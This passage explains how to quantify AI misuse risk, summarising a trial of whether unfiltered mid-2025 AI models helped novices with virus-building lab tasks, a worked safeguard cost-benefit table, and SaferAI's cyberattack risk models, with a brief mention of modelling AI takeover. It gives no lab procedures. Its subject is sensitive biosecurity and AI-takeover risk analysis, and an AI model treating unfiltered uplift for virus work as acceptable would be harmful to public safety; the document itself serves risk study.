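There is experimental evidence on one part of the risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions each in a laboratory. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, while the rest could use only the internet.

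The main outcome was success in three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combined all five of the trial's tasks, including two simpler ones. The estimated increase in success with AI was 1.42-fold on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and 1.32-fold for the three core tasks together. People with AI also got further through most of the steps, although both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

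A newspaper could fairly report either "no significant effect" or "up to 2.6 times more success". To see what each would mean for policy, suppose that without AI there is a 1% chance each year that a novice causes an outbreak that does £100 billion of damage. Suppose also that a safeguard that removes all the help from AI costs £300 million a year.

| Assumed effect of AI on success | Extra expected damage per year | Is the safeguard worth its cost? |
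|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | −£260 million | No |
| No effect | £0 | No |
| 1.32 times | £320 million | Just |
| 1.42 times | £420 million | Yes |
| 2.25 times, as the experts predicted | £1.25 billion | Yes |
| 2.62 times | £1.62 billion | Yes |

The safeguard breaks even at an effect of 1.3 times. Someone who reads "not significant" as "no effect" will reject it, and someone who plans for the top of the interval will pay up to £1.62 billion for it. Neither uses the best available estimate. The extra damage rises in proportion to the effect, so the planner needs only the average effect to make this choice. The interval matters when she decides whether to pay for another trial, because her estimate is close to the break-even point and a trial with four times as many people would make the interval roughly half as wide.

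She would need to adjust these figures before using them. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. AI models have also improved since mid-2025, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems. The table's 1% yearly risk is invented, and a real planner would probably be much less sure of that number than of the effect of AI.

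### Models that give a full distribution

A quantitative risk model could carry all these uncertainties through to the final answer. The most developed examples cover narrower harms than extinction. In late 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. Experts, and language models acting as experts, supplied estimates with ranges, and a simulation combined them. The result is a distribution of harm, which will be too narrow if the experts understated their uncertainty.

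Cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to compare at least some of these estimates with real losses. For an AI takeover, they would have to rely on judgement at every step. Modellers can make those judgements easier to check by publishing the estimate for each step, their assumptions about how the steps are related, and both the arithmetic mean and the full distribution. A planner who doubts an estimate could then replace it and see whether the risk crosses her break-even point.
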